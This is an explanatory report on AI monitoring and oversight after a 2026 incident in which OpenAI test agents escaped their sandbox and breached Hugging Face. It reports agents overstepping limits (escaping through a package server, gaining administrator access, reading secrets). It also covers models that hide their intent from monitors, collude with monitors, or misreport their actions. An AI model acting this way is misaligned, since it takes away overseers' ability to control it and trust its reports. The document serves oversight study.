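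The warning signs look clearer now than they would have at the time. OpenAI has not published how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless, so nobody outside the company can judge how unusual the one on 27 June was. Even so, OpenAI accepted in its post of 26 August that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". The technical report, published the same day, says only that they "could have".

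### OpenAI's later figures

After the incident, OpenAI extended its monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that monitoring is now required for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and evaluation in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools.

The system works in stages. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity each time it produces a token (a word or part of a word) and pass possible problems to other models, which examine the original model's reasoning and tool use. Business Today adds that investigative agents can read the full transcript and decide whether a person needs to step in. Most activity never reaches the later stages, so OpenAI can make them more thorough.

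The company's published figures measure different parts of the response:

| Figure | What the clock measures | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | From the monitoring system picking up a concern to an alert | A goal |
| About 30 minutes | From the agents' escape to an alert | A replay of the July incident |
| 15 minutes, then 3 | From a model reaching the internet to a flag, then to a person reviewing it | One live case in September |
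| 30 minutes | From a severe alert to the point when staff should pause the activity if still in doubt | A rule for staff |
| About 2.5 hours | From the September alert to a manual shutdown | The same live case |
| 35 seconds | From a stop instruction to the end of model output | A maximum stated by OpenAI |

The times for the goal, the rule and the stop control add up to just over an hour. That would have been fast enough in July, when the window was more than three days. It would also have stopped the agents on 19 July about an hour and a half before they read the 956 secrets. But the time in the goal for alerts is counted only from when the monitoring system detects something, so the true total could be longer.

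In other cases an hour may be too long. According to OpenAI, one of its models that posted its result to a public code site against instructions needed about an hour to find a way out of its restricted environment. Even if monitoring had detected the attempt immediately, a team that took the full hour allowed would have stopped the model at about the moment it got out. Once inside Hugging Face, the agents also moved quickly, going from control of one process to administrator access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours.

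### The replay and the live case

Business Today reports that the replayed alert came about 30 minutes after the agents' escape and more than 30 hours before the breach. These figures don't fit an escape at 00:06 on 8 July, because an alert half an hour later would have come 76 hours before the breach. OpenAI may be counting from a later event. Its technical report describes an agent getting past the network controls on the night of 9 July, and The Decoder's summary of press reports also dates the first escape attempts to 9 July. If OpenAI is counting from that night, agents had been reaching the internet for nearly two days before the replayed alert.

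OpenAI claims in its own post only that its current system would have alerted the security team "more than a day" before the breach. On either account, staff would have had time to act, but it is less clear that they would have, since they had already examined an alert on 27 June, found the message board and let the run continue.

The replay was also a fairly easy test for the monitor. By then the company knew what had happened and, during its investigation, had improved its monitoring methods to recognise this kind of behaviour. The agents had also written openly about what they were doing, which other models may not do. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* mentions earlier OpenAI research finding that monitoring a model's reasoning doesn't eliminate all misbehaviour and can cause a model to hide its intent.

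The September case, in which a model in training reached an outside chatbot, is better evidence about the whole response, although it is only one case. The monitor flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, so detection worked well. But according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, the run did not stop automatically as expected, which caused confusion about whether it should have stopped at all. Someone shut it down manually about 2.5 hours later.

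OpenAI had published its 30-minute rule the month before. If the rule covered this alert, staff took about five times as long as it allows. The Next Web had written that a run "stops" if staff cannot clear the flag in time, which sounds automatic. But OpenAI's own page says that the teams are "expected to pause the activity", so the pause depends on a person. A plan's reviewer should look for this difference, because "the run stops" leaves out the assumption that somebody will stop it.

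The case also shows how automation can slow people down. Someone who expects a machine to stop a run has a reason to wait, and if the run continues, may wonder whether the machine has classified it as safe. The alert could help by showing whether the run is still producing output and, if so, who has to stop it. The coding agent's company could test this by switching off the automatic pause during a drill, without telling the engineer, and timing how long she takes to notice that the run hasn't stopped.

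### The 35-second stop

In November 2026, OpenAI announced a stop control called Control Room. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) says that each research job gets an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue before producing more output. If someone cancels the job, Control Room refuses its later requests. Stopping a job takes 35 seconds because the software stores recent permissions for a short time to handle the volume of requests.

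Control Room is designed to handle some of its own failures. If it becomes unavailable, the software refuses all requests until it returns. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, this protection already covered research on frontier models when OpenAI announced the system, and the company planned to extend it to other research within days. OpenAI also keeps checking for models running outside the system.

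Control Room would probably have shortened the last step in September, but it would not have settled the confusion about whether to stop. The monitor's ability to send the stop instruction itself is more important for that case. In August, OpenAI described fully automatic shutdown for severe problems as an end goal. Until the company has shown that automatic shutdown works in a live emergency, a reviewer shouldn't replace the whole 2.5 hours with 35 seconds.

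Stopping a model's output also doesn't undo what the model has started. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the research process may keep running after it loses access to the model. In July, the agents had placed a program on Hugging Face's servers that collected and carried out instructions. Cutting off the model would have stopped the agents from sending new instructions but left the program in place. CIOL also notes that OpenAI has not disclosed independent test results, how often it has used the kill switch, or how many stops were false alarms.

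### What monitoring costs

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the model activity it covers, though this varies widely between kinds of work. If the coding agent's company spent $1 million a year running its agent, monitoring every session at that rate would add about $200,000. OpenAI's total monitoring cost is harder to estimate because, as The Next Web reports, the company has not said what share of its computing it monitors.

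Cost helps explain why developers leave some activity unmonitored. Before July, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, which was training its frontier models and using them internally. That was a reasonable way to save money, but it relied on the assumption that problems would start there.

If the coding agent's company monitored a random one in four sessions, the cost would fall to about $50,000, but three-quarters of harmful sessions would go unchecked, leaving individual customers with little protection. Sampling can reveal a fault that affects many sessions, so it may help the company decide whether to withdraw an update, but it cannot be the main way to stop a single session from destroying a database within two hours.

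### What carries over from testing to release

The Hugging Face incident happened in internal tests without the safeguards customers get, and it mainly involved a model OpenAI never meant to release, so it is poor evidence of how often a released product would behave this way. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that Auto-review, the safeguard that checks risky actions in its coding product, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the tested runs.

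The delays are more likely to recur after a release, because they came from how people passed on information and made decisions. Stopping should have been easy during testing, because OpenAI owned the machines the agents were running on, and a pause would have lost it time and test results without interrupting any customer's work. Staff still advised against stopping on 27 June. After a release, they would also have to consider the customers who depended on the system, which could make them hesitate longer.

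Some of the newer figures apply only to research. Raj reports that OpenAI has separate tools for taking down the models it offers to customers, so a reviewer can't assume that those models will stop within 35 seconds. IT之家 reports that once employees start using a model for real work, OpenAI relies more on live monitoring, the model's training and other safeguards, because staff can give the model wider access.

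The coding agent's company could remove most of the delay by letting the second model pause a session as soon as it raises a flag. Detection and action would then take 10 minutes in total, and the engineer could decide afterwards. Suppose each pause costs a customer $200 and a destroyed database costs $200,000. If the pause reliably prevents the loss, pausing on every flag is worthwhile if more than one flag in 1,000 is genuine.

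At 40 flags a day, though, the pauses would cost customers a total of $8,000 a day, and some customers would probably ask to turn the feature off. Pauses would also have to wait for a point when the data is intact, which could add to the 10 minutes. For a customer whose agent controls the backups, the window may be only a few minutes long, so even an automatic pause could come too late. The company would have to block destructive commands before they run, take control of the backups away from the agent, or leave that customer out of the release.

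## How can monitoring show that an assumption no longer holds?

A customer might turn off human approval in March, and the coding agent might not run a destructive command on that customer's system until June. An alarm for harmful sessions would have nothing to detect during those three months. If the company also monitors the assumption that customers keep approval on, it has three months to act instead of two hours.

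### Why 600 measures did not help

Before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, NASA's shuttle programme was collecting 600 measures a month. Leveson writes that none of them helped to predict the accident or showed that the programme was becoming riskier. She was writing with hindsight, but such a long list would have been hard to use at the time too. If each measure has a 1% chance of looking unusual in a given month for no important reason, about six will look unusual every month, and staff will learn to ignore unusual readings.

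A measure can also be accurate but describe the wrong thing. Leveson cites an investigation of major incidents at BP's Grangemouth site, which suggested that companies may feel safer than they are if they focus on injuries to individual workers rather than on the safety of the industrial process. A dashboard for the coding agent might show customer complaints and the time saved on each task. If customers turned off human approval, both figures could improve, because staff would no longer have to stop to answer requests.

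According to Leveson, the causes of the Columbia accident included unsafe exceptions to technical requirements, exceptions that became routine, and reviews so slow that engineers worked around them. NASA could have tracked all of these, but only after recognising that the shuttle's safety depended on the reviews.

### One assumption and one prepared action

Leveson's alternative starts from the assumptions. For each one that could fail, planners choose a leading indicator, which works much like a signpost. They write down which assumption the indicator tracks, how and when someone will check it, and what they will do if the assumption has failed. They can drop any measure that isn't linked to an assumption.

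After the accident, NASA gave an independent authority responsibility for technical standards and safety, assuming that it would assess safety decisions independently. Leveson's example of an indicator for this assumption is how long the authority's reviews take. If reviews get slower, engineers may start to bypass them, so NASA would look for the cause and change the process, possibly before anyone had skipped a review. However, her example doesn't specify how much slower reviews must get before NASA acts, so people could keep delaying a response.

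An early version of Leveson's approach identified 250 potential risks for the new authority. Shaping and hedging actions could deal with most of them, so NASA wouldn't have had to check those continually. Leveson suggests that where a procedure keeps an assumption true, it may be enough to check occasionally that people are following the procedure.

Some assumptions are hard to observe. *Introducing a Novel Systems Thinking approach inspired by STPA* (El Badaoui, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) extends Leveson's idea to road safety in the UK. It separates assumptions that someone can measure directly, such as whether a road sign is working, from those that need indirect evidence, such as whether staff are still competent. For the second kind, it suggests audits and training records. The coding agent's company could measure directly whether a customer's engineer approved a command, but it would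 need something like a planted dangerous request to find out whether the engineer had understood it.

For each action or piece of information that a system relies on, El Badaoui and colleagues also ask whether it is available when needed, whether it arrives in time, whether it is accurate, who has authority over it, and within what limits it is valid. For human approval, the last two questions would lead a reviewer to ask who at a customer may turn it off and which commands it covers.

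The road study shows that people can apply the method to a large system, but it provides no evidence that doing so prevents deaths. Its table of example indicators lists owners and corrective actions but no numerical thresholds, although the method requires a threshold for each indicator.

### Indicators in the UL 4600 standard

UL 4600, a safety standard for self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products, requires developers to use safety performance indicators to connect their measurements to a safety case. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)*, a 2021 blog post co-written by Aaron Kane, explains that each indicator needs a measured value, a threshold, and a claim in the safety case that is false if the value crosses the threshold.

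This definition excludes a lot of what companies measure, such as how smoothly a car takes corners, which matters to passengers but may have little to do with crashes. Even a safety measurement doesn't qualify without a threshold. If one camera misses 1% of objects, nobody can tell whether that is good enough without knowing what the car's other sensors will catch. "The second model missed 4% of planted sessions" is incomplete for the same reason.

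A violation may also be visible only when incidents are counted across a whole fleet, because monitoring each car separately would treat them as unrelated. Suppose a safety case allows one incident of a certain kind per 100 million kilometres, and the fleet has driven 50 million. If the claim is true, there is still a 39% chance of at least one incident by then, so a single incident is weak evidence against it. The chance of three or more is only about 1.4%, so three would be a good reason to reject the claim.

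*Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) explains that the standard divides indicators into leading ones, which warn of possible trouble, and lagging ones, which record events such as collisions. The standard doesn't allow a developer to rely on lagging indicators alone. It also strongly recommends comparing the two, so that the developer can correct the leading indicators if they predict fewer incidents than the lagging ones record.

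An indicator can show that a claim is false but not that it is true, because the claim may fail in a way the indicator doesn't measure. A large safety case also has more claims than anyone can monitor. If none of the coding agent's indicators has crossed its threshold, the company knows only that it hasn't seen any of the failures it chose to look for.

### Keeping the safety case up to date

When an indicator shows that a claim is false, someone has to change the safety case that relied on it. In 2024, Buhl and colleagues wrote that when and how developers should update safety cases after deployment still needed research. Barrett and colleagues have since proposed that a safety case should specify the events that require a new assessment, such as a model update or new information about threats. They also want it to state the model version, deployment context and capability limits within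 which it holds.

An argument can weaken even if the system stays the same. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) gives the example of a harmful plan in which a step that doesn't involve AI becomes easier. A model's help with the other steps is then more dangerous than it was at release.

Different claims need different triggers for review. In the coding agent's withdrawal argument, the claim that the second model flags harmful sessions within 5 minutes needs a new test whenever the company updates either model. The claim that destroying data takes at least 120 minutes depends on how customers keep their backups, so a change to a backup schedule should trigger a review. A company that reviewed the argument only when it released a new model would miss that change.

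*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) proposes a pattern for AI systems that change often. Evidence carries a timestamp and a link to earlier versions, and indicators with alert thresholds support particular claims. The developer can also argue that a new version is as safe as the one before. This is less work than starting again, but small losses can add up. If the company accepts any update that lowers the share of planted sessions caught by at most one percentage point, a monitor that began by catching 98% could catch only 86% after twelve monthly updates without failing a comparison. Also comparing each update with the original version would prevent this.

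*Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a paper about AI systems that learn to predict how their surroundings will change, distinguishes adapting a system from renewing the argument that it is safe. An update can fix the intended problem and still make the system less safe in another way. The paper suggests trying an update before giving it full authority. The coding agent's company could let a new version propose commands for a week while the old version does the work, then compare the proposed commands with those the old version ran.

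### One indicator in full

The obvious way to monitor "customers will keep human approval on" is to read the setting. But a customer could leave the setting on and write a small program that clicks "approve" every time. The company should therefore also look at what happened to each command. A complete indicator might look like this:

| Part | The company's choice |
|---|---|
| Assumption | At all 200 customers, a person approves every command that changes a live system |
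| Measure | The number of these commands that run without a recorded approval |
| Data source | The company's record of commands, matched with approval records from the customer's system |
| Threshold | One command at one customer |
| Delay | Less than a minute from the command to the alert |
| Cost of false alarms | About $19,200 a year |
| Owner | The head of security, with a named deputy |
| Response | The customer's agent goes into restricted mode at once, and the owner phones the customer that day. If five customers cross the threshold in a month, the company blocks destructive commands for all customers until it has revised its safety argument |

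The threshold is low because an average would hide the problem. If one customer turns approval off, a dashboard will show that 99.5% of customers still have it on, but that one customer no longer has a safeguard that the safety argument assumes is in place.

The delay matters because harm can follow within the 120-minute response window. A daily report could arrive 24 hours late, after the customer had run about 50 tasks without approval. Even an immediate alert comes after the first unapproved command has run. To prevent that command, the company would have to make the agent refuse any live change that lacks approval. The indicator would then show whether this safeguard was working.

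The estimate is eight false alarms a month, which might happen when an approval record is missing or when the "live" system is only a test copy. Each one puts the customer's agent into restricted mode for an hour, which costs $200. If a destroyed database costs $200,000, as in the earlier example, the indicator is worthwhile if it prevents at least one such loss every ten years. This calculation leaves out the engineers' time and the customers' frustration.

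The head of security owns the indicator because a sales manager would have to restrict customers whose contracts count towards his targets.

This indicator still can't detect the program that clicks "approve", or a tired engineer who does the same. To catch these cases, the company can count suspiciously fast approvals, the signpost from the premortem. Suppose that 5% of approvals in the pilot took less than two seconds. A customer with 60 requests a day would average about three fast approvals. If the company raised an alarm whenever a customer's share of fast approvals reached 15% in a day, chance alone would cause about four false alarms a week across 200 such customers.

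If the company counted over a week, it could lower the threshold to 10% and still expect less than one false alarm a year, but it might learn of a change up to a week late. That delay is probably acceptable for engineers whose habits change over hundreds of sessions, as those of Claude Code's users seemed to, but not for a program that suddenly starts approving everything. The company could add a separate alarm for a customer whose approvals are nearly all fast.

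These calculations assume that customers are alike and that fast approvals don't come in clusters. A customer whose commands are all short would set off the alarm every week. The company could avoid this by giving each customer its own baseline, but if an engineer never read the commands, the baseline would make that look normal.

### What practitioners reported in 2026

Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) found that few organisations had an agreed standard to follow for any of these choices. For their US National Institute of Standards and Technology report, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, they held three workshops in April and May 2025, with more than 250 participants from government, companies and research, and reviewed 87 papers.

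Participants said that it was often unclear what to monitor, how to monitor it, and what the plan was once someone detected an anomaly. They asked whether anyone had established a baseline for normal performance, and wanted thresholds that would trigger a review or a correction. A company can therefore collect a lot of data and still be unable to tell whether an assumption has failed.

Finding out whether an AI system's output was correct can be slow, expensive or impossible. This is a good reason to monitor assumptions as well as harm. It may take weeks to discover that a command damaged a customer's records, but a log can show straight away that nobody approved the command.

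The way organisations run their systems also causes problems, because logs are often scattered across many machines. Participants thought organisations should learn more from telemetry, the data that software sends back about its own use. They warned that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. Monitoring also costs money, and one participant said there was no incentive to build it without customers' support. The coding agent's customers might see approval monitoring mainly as an interruption to their work.

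Rao and colleagues noticed that comments about how people interact with AI systems made up a larger share of the workshop material than of the published research, and suggested that the subject may be underexplored. The subject includes whether engineers read what they approve, so the company would have little published experience to draw on when choosing its two-second limit.

The report lists problems people raised but doesn't measure how common they are. The workshops also took place before the incidents of summer 2026, after which OpenAI, for one, greatly extended its monitoring. But those changes concerned a developer's own research, while many of the participants' complaints were about systems that other organisations were using.

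### What a developer can observe after release

When the company's own staff used the coding agent, the company could see every command and approval, and ask the employee about any that looked odd. Monitoring works best in this situation, as long as staff use the agent only through systems the company logs.

With selected customers, the company's monitoring depends on what the contract allows. The company has the record of commands, but a customer may refuse to send approval records or may connect the agent to software that the company can't inspect. Rao and colleagues report that developers, hosts and providers often each have only part of the information they need. They also mention employees who use AI services through personal accounts, which the customer's contract would not cover. The company could require approval records as a condition of access and treat missing records as a violation.

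If the company offered the agent to the public, it would know much less about who was using it. Workshop participants wanted to know whether a system's users were, for example, children or doctors, because that changes what is at stake. They wanted to learn this without collecting details that identify anyone. Tools that summarise usage, such as Anthropic's Clio, can help, but Clio can't determine for certain what a person intended with a request. The coding agent's company might therefore see that thousands of people had turned approval off without being able to tell which of them were working on live systems.

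Once people can download the weights, the company gets almost no data. It can't read the approval setting on someone else's computer, and the user may have removed the approval step entirely. One workshop participant said open-weight models are "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". The company has to rely on indirect evidence, such as incident reports, surveys, and its own tests of versions that other people have published. This evidence can show that some users have removed approval, but not how many, so the company has no figure to compare with a threshold. A plan for downloadable weights should therefore assume from the first day that approval is off.

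Privacy limits monitoring under every form of release. Activity logs may contain personal data that a developer can't legally share without consent, and promises to business customers can block sharing too. Removing names may not be enough, because the time and details of an agent's activities can help identify its user.

An indicator based on a specific assumption can require less data than a general dashboard, because the company knows in advance what question it wants to answer. To count unapproved commands, the company needs the customer's identity, the time, whether the system was live, and whether someone approved the command. It doesn't need the text of the command, though it could ask for that with the customer's permission if an alert needs investigating.

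Measuring fast approvals is harder to justify because, at a customer with only one engineer, it records how carefully that person works, and a manager might use it to judge her. Reporting weekly totals for each customer would protect engineers in large teams, but not one who works alone. For small customers, the company may have to rely on planting an occasional test request, with the engineer's consent in advance.

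### When the monitoring itself fails

A plan that relies on monitoring assumes that the monitoring works. At the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, where a gas release in 1984 caused one of the worst industrial accidents in history, a refrigeration unit was supposed to keep a dangerous chemical cool. Leveson describes how the plant turned the unit off, probably to save money, and raised the temperature at which an alarm would sound, which removed the early warning. On a smaller scale, the coding agent's company could lose its own early warning by raising its limit for fast approvals after a month of annoying alerts. Changing a threshold should therefore require as much justification as changing the safeguard it monitors.

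Ratiu and colleagues propose a second set of indicators to show when the first set isn't working. Five of their ideas would apply to the coding agent as follows:

| What happens | What it suggests | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| A customer loses data although every indicator looked normal | The indicators don't cover this kind of failure | Find the missing assumption and add an indicator |
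| New alerts arrive before staff have analysed earlier ones of the same kind | The team can't keep up | Restrict the agent now and finish the analysis later |
| Nobody can find the cause of an alert | The logs don't contain enough detail | Record more about each session |
| A customer turns approval off again after a phone call | The response doesn't work | Replace the call with a block on live changes |
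| Alerts continue after the company has restricted the agent | The restriction is too weak | Tighten it or withdraw the agent |

Ratiu and colleagues say their set is incomplete, and they had not yet tested it. Some warnings also come late. The company discovers the gap in the table's first row only after a customer has lost data, so it should also test its monitoring. For example, each week it could turn off approval for an invented customer and check that the alert reaches the head of security.

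People may also change their behaviour to suit a measure. The workshop participants mentioned Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control something. If engineers learn that approving a command in under two seconds leads to a phone call, some will wait three seconds and still not read it. The number of alerts would fall, and the company might conclude that its customers had become more careful.

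AI systems may adapt too. Rao and colleagues cite research suggesting that a system aware of monitoring could misrepresent its intentions and abilities. That would weaken the coding agent's second model, which relies on the agent's account of its work.

Stelling and colleagues suggested that automated monitoring might depend on the assumptions that the model's written reasoning reflects how it really reaches its answers, and that the monitor and the model don't work together to deceive the developer. Researchers cited by Rao and colleagues expect that developers may have to accept models that are slightly less capable or cost more to run to keep their reasoning readable enough for monitors to follow.

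The coding agent's company could treat readable reasoning as another assumption and track it with an indicator. Each month it could give the agent 200 test tasks that are very hard to solve without a hint, include the hint, and count how often the agent's written reasoning mentions using it. If the share fell from 80% to 50% after an update, a lack of warnings from the second model would be weaker evidence that the agent was behaving as it should. The company could plan in advance to respond to such a drop by having the second model read the customer's own record of commands instead.

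## What makes a developer act on a weak assumption once it is found?

Two years before the 1984 gas release at Bhopal, auditors found that many of the plant's safety devices, including its alarms, were broken or inadequate. According to Leveson, they also noted most of the practices that later led directly to the accident, such as working with leaking valves and bad pressure gauges. The plant never fixed these faults, and its owner, Union Carbide, didn't check whether it had. A similar accident killed one person the year before the disaster, and the plant still didn't change its practices.

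The plant was losing money, and Union Carbide had ordered its managers to cut costs without considering the effect on safety. The auditors were asking those same managers for repairs. Leveson also describes a bias called defensive avoidance, in which people dismiss or play down a warning because it is stressful or conflicts with another goal. The coding agent's release manager might do this if a red team reported a serious weakness a week before launch. Whether the company acts on the report then depends on who else sees it, whether any of them can delay the release, and who can overrule them.

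### What OpenAI knew before July 2026

OpenAI staff saw agents misbehaving in May and June but didn't stop the tests, according to the company's own account of the Hugging Face incident, summarised in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, said monitoring was not running on the model that escaped because OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do.

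OpenAI engineer Abhishek Bhardwaj had described a similar danger at a conference on 1 July where, according to The Stack, he said a model might try to take control of the machine it was running on because it was too eager to help. He explained how OpenAI isolates each agent in its own virtual machine. By OpenAI's account, the agents got out through a package server it had deliberately let them use, and the isolation itself didn't fail. The company had therefore recognised the danger and put a lot of work into one barrier, but relied on a weaker assumption about the server.

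The *Financial Times* reported a more direct warning. According to The Stack, the newspaper wrote after the incident that OpenAI had been "warned that its training approach could lead to a breakaway hacking incident". Earlier tests had reportedly shown that models could escape their environments and attempt real damage. If this is right, underestimating the model was only part of the company's problem.

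California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The attorney general's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped. No court has tested this allegation. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has found, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

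If staff missed the signs, OpenAI needed better monitoring and a quicker way to report what people saw. But if managers understood the signs and continued anyway, better monitoring would only have given them more warnings to ignore, and OpenAI needed someone else who could stop the tests.

### Who can stop a release

The table compares four kinds of reviewer, using OpenAI and California as examples.

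| Reviewer | Evidence available | Power over a release | Who can overrule or ignore the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Reports on each model's capabilities and safeguards | Makes recommendations | The chief executive or a delegate |
| OpenAI's board and its safety committee | Reports that the committee requires from the company's leaders | The board can reverse a decision | Nobody named in the company's framework |
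| Outside assessors working within OpenAI | Whatever each agreement covers | None announced, though most will publish findings | OpenAI's leaders |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Developers' own reports on risks from internal use | None | The developer |

The internal group probably knows a model best before release, but it has little independence. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, the company's leaders appoint the group's members and its chair, usually for a year at a time. They can reject its advice or decide without it, so that the group cannot "filibuster" a release by endlessly asking for more evidence. But a chief executive who wants to release a model therefore also chooses the people who review it and can disregard them.

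Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with some limits for sensitive information. This makes it harder for leaders to reject advice without anyone in the company knowing. But employees who object can only raise a concern, which the company investigates.

OpenAI said on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. Its *Safety* page lists no new version among its posts from 7 October to 9 November, so outsiders can't yet check whether the rewrite gives the safety group more power. In the 2025 version, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the "Critical" level. On 1 September, two weeks after announcing the rewrite, it said that GPT-6 Astra had reached this level in cybersecurity.

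The 2025 version also calls for OpenAI to stop developing such a model further until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which announced the rating, has a section on those safeguards. That may satisfy the rule, but OpenAI wrote the rule, specified the safeguards and decided they were good enough.

OpenAI has also changed who is in charge of safety. In July, Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* that an executive responsible for both research and safety would take over as head of safety. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026), the *Financial Times* later reported that the company had dissolved its Preparedness team. OpenAI denied this and said its specialists in each kind of risk report to its head of safety.

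An executive who runs both research and safety has a reason to play down problems that would delay research, but she can also stop the research herself. In August, Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said staff could not continue their training runs until the runs met the new requirements, however long that took (Business Today, *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*).

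A board is harder for a chief executive to overrule, but it depends on other people to tell it when something is wrong. OpenAI's board committee can require reports from the company's leaders, but it has to know what to ask for. In May, news of the agents' message board didn't reach the people who led incident response, so it was unlikely to reach the directors. The coding agent's company could avoid this by letting the red team send its report to a board member without going through the release manager.

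### The assessors inside OpenAI

Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters in September that outsiders can't completely trust developers' own accounts of how safe their models are. He added that published tests may not represent how developers use models internally (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). That month Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access".

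GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that embedded assessments run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear way to escalate serious findings. It also recommends that they cover at least the monitoring of internal agents, the agents' permissions and security controls, and model alignment.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes their terms:

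| Assessor | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the broad survey that METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no public results on models used only internally |
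| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Written mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

These terms give outsiders more access than a test of a finished model would, but far less than an employee has. None of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. Such a rule might have made someone on the team that noticed the message board in May hesitate to tell the assessors. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

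Apollo has some protection against censorship. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removal affects its conclusions. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

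thezvi points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Transluce may come closest, because it and OpenAI plan a second assessment in early 2027 that would include information on how test results affect release decisions. That information would help show whether OpenAI acts on the weaknesses its tests find.

### What the law requires

According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI links its agreements with the four assessors to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which the company agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. But the accord is voluntary. The UK's AI Security Institute also relies on cooperation. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it offers to help develop standards but doesn't seek to impose requirements.

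Three US states have passed laws that cover the internal use of advanced models, but only California's SB 53 was in effect in summer 2026, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use, and to review whether their safeguards are adequate when they decide to release a model or use it extensively themselves. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, has nearly identical wording on internal use but lets a state department add regulations.

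Neither law sets a minimum standard for those safeguards. In California, the largest developers send private reports on internal risks to the Office of Emergency Services every three months or on another reasonable schedule. A single adviser reviews the reports and can tell the attorney general about anything alarming, but the law doesn't let the state order a developer to change its plans. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that how California carries out the law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

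Illinois's SB 315 will require outside audits from January 2028. The auditors will check whether a developer follows its own safety plan, but not whether the plan is good. If the coding agent's company had promised to restrict a customer within 30 minutes and took 40, an auditor could report a violation. If it had only promised to "respond as appropriate", the same response would probably pass. These audits could therefore encourage developers to write vaguer plans, unless the law also requires plans to specify triggers, deadlines and the people responsible.

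The laws also have a high threshold for reporting incidents. Transformer quotes a commentator who thought the Hugging Face incident seemingly wouldn't have qualified under any of the three laws.

A court can overrule a developer, but usually only after something has gone wrong. California sued OpenAI about four months after the breach, under laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance. The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from those the state considers risky. The threat of such a suit may make other developers more careful, but it can't replace a reviewer who sees the evidence before release.

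### Two decisions about Astra

OpenAI has withheld a model because of a safety concern and has also released one with restrictions. In September 2026 it halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, academics discuss whether the model stays within what users have authorised and whether it accurately reports what it has done. These problems are especially serious together, because a user who relies on the model's report may not find out that it did something they hadn't authorised.

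Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, thought OpenAI was right to withhold the model, which he compared to a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He added that the published information didn't show how likely the model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford also welcomed the decision, but wanted independent oversight of how companies make such choices. The case shows that a developer can stop a release voluntarily, but not that OpenAI would do so if the safety group wanted to stop and the chief executive didn't.

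A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra with stronger safeguards, although it had rated the model Critical. The company believed that, with the right tools and access, the model could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Because this ability could help people defend networks as well as attack them, OpenAI had a reason to restrict its use rather than withhold the model.

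### The case for going ahead

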